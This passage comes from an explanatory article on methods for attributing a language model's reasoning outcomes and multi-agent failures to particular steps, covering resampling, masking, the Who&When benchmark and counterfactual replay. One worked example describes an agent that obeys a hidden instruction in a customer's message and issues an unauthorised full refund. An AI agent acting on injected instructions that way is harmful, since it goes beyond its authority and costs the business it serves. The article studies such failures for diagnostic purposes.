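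Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the correct answer, one proposing to convert the number to decimal and the other to convert it step by step. Of the three that led to wrong answers, one mentioned thinking through the conversion, one planned to convert the first few digits to binary, and one observed that the first digit is 0110. That last failure is surprising, because the leading zero is visible in 0110. Five examples can't establish how often each approach works, but they suggest that noticing the relevant fact was less useful than choosing a calculation that gives the right answer even if the model overlooks that fact.

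One of the successful replacements proposes the same plan as sentence 13 in different words. If the model often returned to that plan, its reasoning was less likely to go elsewhere than the high score suggests, because counterfactual importance doesn't account for how likely the alternatives were.

Forced answers don't show this turn at all, as Bogdan and colleagues point out. At sentence 13 the trace contains a good plan and a wrong answer, 20, so a model that has to answer immediately has little except the 20 to base its answer on.

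### What the answer was built from

The model set up the sum in sentences 15 to 19 and worked it out in sentences 20 to 33. It then compared the total with powers of two and got 19 at sentence 41. The written answer came from this calculation. But once the model had chosen to convert the number to decimal, it would probably have done much the same calculation in most runs, so resampling partway through should reveal little.

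Changing one of the smaller products is a poor test of whether the model used the calculation, because a model that followed the altered sum faithfully would still answer 19. The first product, 6 × 65,536, is 393,216, and the four remaining digits can add at most 65,535, so the total has to lie between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. Mathematically, the number of bits was settled at sentence 23, but the model still worked out the other products and used the full total at sentence 39.

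The total could be wrong by 100,000 in either direction without changing the answer. The True Thinking Score makes small changes to numbers, so it could label these steps decorative even if the model had used every one of them. A better test would change the total to 219,430, which has 18 bits. If the model then answered 18, it would almost certainly have used the altered number, because neither the shortcut nor the correct calculation gives 18.

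The analyst would also have to change every copy of the total, 419,430, which appears in nine of the 74 sentences. The model repeats the whole sum in sentences 50 to 58. Hiding only sentence 32, where the total first appears, leaves eight copies.

| Sentences | What the model writes | Part in the answer of 19 | Evidence on where it could have gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–11 | Multiplies five digits by four bits | Supports the rival answer, 20 | Accuracy falls from sentence 6 |
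| 12 | Doubts the 20 and suggests checks | Prompts a check, with masking links to sentences 43 and 66 | Accuracy is still falling |
| 13 | Chooses decimal conversion | Sets up the calculation | Accuracy rises sharply |
| 15–41 | Calculates 419,430 and gets 19 bits | Supplies the answer | Probably predetermined for the most part |
| 42–73 | Notices the conflict, repeats the sum, looks for an explanation | Supports 19 against 20 | Accuracy settles at 100% only after sentence 73 |

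None of the five masking links that Bogdan and colleagues single out begins at sentence 13. The two results are compatible because, once the sum is written out, the model can continue from it without attending to the earlier decision to do it.

The arithmetic in this trace was correct both times, and the runs at risk seem to be those in which the model never does the sum. An engineer with only the masking results might still try to make the model more reliable by checking its arithmetic. With only the resampling results, the engineer would know to encourage decimal conversion but might not notice that the answer depends on a total the model could have miscopied.

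### How weakly the methods agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared their methods across all 20 traces with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank items in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. All the comparisons concern a sentence's influence on later sentences, not on the final answer.

| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
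| Masking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Masking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Attention from receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention from receiver heads and masking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The researchers consider the agreement between masking and resampling substantial, given how differently the two methods work. The agreement is real, since the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and each method flags its top 10% of pairs, a correlation of 0.20 means that only about 17% of the pairs flagged by one method are also flagged by the other, compared with 10% by chance.

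Sampling error could explain part of this, because the resampling score for a pair of sentences is the difference between two estimated rates. With 100 rollouts for one rate and 50 for the other, the score's standard error is five to eight percentage points for a sentence that appears in 10% to 30% of rollouts. A trace of 144 sentences has about 10,000 pairs. In most of them, one sentence probably has almost no effect on the other, so noise largely determines how those pairs rank.

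A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much noise it would take:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in the resampling scores that is not sampling error. For a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.20, the reliability would have to be about 0.06. If the reliability were 0.5, the true correlation would be only 0.28. An analyst can estimate the reliability by splitting the rollouts in half and checking how well the two resulting maps agree.

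Rollout noise can't explain the correlation of 0.19 between receiver heads and masking in the last row of the table, because neither method uses rollouts. The correlation must be low mostly because the two methods measure different things, or because one of them measures its target badly. Position also affects attention, since attention from sentence 100 is divided among many more earlier sentences than attention from sentence 20.

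Masking and resampling also measure different effects, since only resampling includes indirect ones. Fewer intermediate steps can fit between sentences that are close together, so the methods should agree better on those pairs, and they do. But they could also agree better because nearby sentences tend to have larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from noise. Both scores may also fall with distance, which alone would produce some correlation between them. Comparing only pairs that are the same distance apart would remove that source of correlation.

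The two maps can also disagree in sign. In the trace about page numbers, a sentence that added up the 4s made a later recheck 22 percentage points less likely, so resampling gives that link a negative score. Masking uses KL divergence, which is never negative, so it would give a strong suppressing effect a large positive score. To compare the maps, an analyst should use the absolute value of the resampling effect.

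A small replication gives similar results. In a five-day training project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the methods to invented criminal cases in which a model had to decide guilt or innocence. The correlation between attention and resampling importance was 0.23, and the most important sentences mostly restated facts rather than making plans. They saw very little overlap between the measures, though they judged this by eye and used different models for different methods.

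JeaniceK and colleagues found a masking link from sentence 3 to sentence 19 of a drug case. They suspect that it reflects repeated wording, because both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The same doubt applies to the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 in the base-16 trace, since both sentences mention leading zeros.

### Which step made an agent fail?

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as opening web pages or running code, and reading the results. In a multi-agent system, several models with different roles take turns. When such a system fails, its developers want to know which step to fix. They face the same two questions, what drove the answer and where the reasoning could have gone elsewhere, but the stakes are higher and the traces are longer.

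*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and labelling which agent made the "decisive error" in each run, and at which step. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

The definition is ambiguous. Under it, the steps before the correction stay the same and the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive almost automatically, because once it is corrected, the run has no mistakes left and should succeed. But the researchers also stress that some mistakes do not cause failure. On a looser reading, the agents carry on from the corrected step and succeed with some probability, which the experts could not measure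 by reading a log.

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used much the same definition but re-ran the systems. The researchers gave a language model, DeepSeek-R1, the failed run, its error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, the model proposed a small correction to each step in turn, and the system continued from there. The first step where a correction led to success was labelled the decisive error. The researchers used these labels, along with others, to train an eight-billion-parameter model to find decisive errors.

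The table gives accuracy on Who&When for judges that did not have the correct answer to the task. Developers built some of the systems by hand, and an algorithm generated the others.

| Judge | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.4% | 8.8% | 51.1% | 16.6% |
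| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 19.0% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.8% | 20.7% | 63.7% | 37.3% |

In the generated systems, GPT-4o did worse than chance at finding the step. The other two models did much better, but in the hand-built systems, whose logs have up to 130 steps, they still missed it about four times in five. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

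### Errors in the judges and in the labels

A low score can also mean the label is wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and found the labels uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they saw no clear error at the labelled step. Nine contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own point of failure. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

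Experts also disagree when they work independently. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which three experts marked every step of 289 failed runs and differed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought starting with code was acceptable.

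In and colleagues conclude that earlier work underrated language models by marking reasonable answers as wrong. They are probably partly right. But a benchmark that accepts several answers is also easier, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the judge has found what caused the failure.

### Fault or a chance of rescue

A decisive error is a step where a correction would have saved the run. Even with perfect labels, that step is not always the one at fault. For example, if a driver crashes because the brakes fail, taking the train would have prevented the crash, but the brakes were at fault, not the decision to drive.

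In one of AgenTracer's examples, the task was to find the region with the highest infant formula sales in the first quarter of 2024. An agent downloaded a file with the wrong date at step 2, and the mistake became apparent only at step 11. Blaming step 2 is sensible. But if a correction at step 1 had told the agent to check the date of any file, the run would also have succeeded, and the rule would have assigned the blame to step 1 because it came earlier, even if nothing was wrong with that step.

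Ma and colleagues found this problem in practice, since several changes could each repair the same failed run. Their method edits a plan or an instruction and lets the system continue. It repaired 18% of failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28% on another. They treat a repair as support for the suspected cause, but a new plan may succeed by avoiding the whole area where the agents went wrong, whatever the original error was.

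A rescue can also happen by luck. Suppose a system would succeed in 20% of re-runs from any early step, whatever the correction. A search that starts at the beginning and re-runs each step once has a 67% chance of at least one success in the first five steps (1 − 0.8⁵). It would then identify one of those steps as the error even if all five were sound. Re-running each step many times with the correction, and equally often without it, addresses this problem.

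Overdetermination causes the opposite error. If either of two mistakes is enough to make a run fail, neither counts as decisive. *DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works if each correction brings some improvement, but it doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes if the run fails just as badly after either is corrected.

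Researchers can plant a fault instead of searching for one. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger dataset called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the cases that then failed. This is better evidence than an expert's reading, but it needs the same control. If 30% of continuations would fail without the planted error and 60% fail with it, the error accounts for only about half of the failures in the dataset.

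Under these definitions, a decisive error identifies a place where outside help would have worked, which is useful for deciding where to add a check. It is not necessarily a branch point, because the correction usually comes from someone who knows the right answer, and the agent might never have made it. It also doesn't measure dependence, since the steps after the correction are new.

### Resampling the agent's own choices

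An analyst can find out where the agent itself might have done better by letting it choose again. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps the actions before a step, samples a new action at that step from the same model, and runs the agent forward many times. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund, and writes a polite confirmation.

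Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the agent wrongly decides to refund in 40% of runs, whatever happens during the lookup. Redrawing either the lookup or the decision then reduces the rate of bad outcomes from 100% in the observed run to 40%. The lookup therefore appears as important as the decision, although it made no difference to the outcome.

Shah's solution is to choose the latest step where redrawing still has a statistically detectable effect, which he calls the point of commitment. This picks out the decision in the example. But suppose the agent still has a 5% chance of stopping before it issues the refund. With 20 rollouts from that step, the analyst would expect the agent to stop in only one, too few to detect an effect. With 200 rollouts it would stop in about ten, and the point of commitment would move to issuing the refund. The step chosen can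 therefore depend on how many rollouts the analyst runs.

Realised shifts avoid this problem. With the 5% chance of stopping included, the probability of a bad outcome is 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 before the lookup, still 0.38 after it, 0.95 after the decision and 1 after the refund. The shifts are therefore 0 for the lookup, 0.57 for the decision and 0.05 for the refund. The decision stands out with any number of rollouts large enough to estimate the shifts.

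Some failures need two bad steps. Suppose each goes wrong with a probability of 0.3, independently, and the run fails only if both do. If we hold one at its bad value and redraw the other, the failure rate drops from 1 to 0.3, so each step seems to account for 0.70. Together they account for 1.40, which is more than the whole effect. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed at their observed values:

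½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The first bracket is what the step adds when the other step is free to vary, and the second is what it adds when the other step is already bad. The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the rise in the failure rate from 0.09 to 1. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 in a simulation of this kind. He tested it only on artificial models where he knew the right answer, so it is unclear how well it works on real agents.

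### Restoring the agent's surroundings

To sample a new continuation of a reasoning trace, an analyst only needs to restore the text. An agent may also have changed files, opened web pages or started programs. If it deleted a file by mistake and the analyst corrects only the record of that action, the file will still be missing when the agent continues. The continuation can show how the agent responds to what it reads, but not what would have happened without the mistake.

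Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should measure whether they have restored a situation correctly before drawing conclusions from it. They saved 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random, then compared runs restored from those points with the originals. Nine of the 24 restored runs differed from the original when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have exposed the problem. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference.

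The final score did not change in any of these cases, and no language model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how much such mismatches affect real agents. But if an analyst compares a restored, corrected run with the original log, a mismatch could easily look like an effect of the correction. It is fairer to compare the corrected run with one that was also restored but not corrected.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

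The evidence an analyst needs depends on the claim, and so does the most likely mistake.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Commonest false inference |
|---|---|---|
| The answer used this fact | Change every copy of the fact to a value that should give a different answer, keep the other text, and see whether the answer follows | The answer did not change when one copy was hidden, so the model ignored the fact |
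| The trace turned here | Rollouts from just before and just after the written step, with a fresh set to confirm a large shift | The step that turned the trace also did the work that produced the answer |
| The model nearly answered otherwise | The probability of each plausible alternative at that step, and rollouts from each one | The answer distribution stayed flat along the written text, so there was no other way to go |
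| Changing this step would prevent the outcome | Many re-runs with the change and as many without it, from the same restored state | The change prevented the outcome, so the original step was at fault |
| This step was at fault | An agreed standard for what the agent should have done, and a test of whether the failure depended on the departure from it | The earliest step where a correction rescues the run must be the cause |
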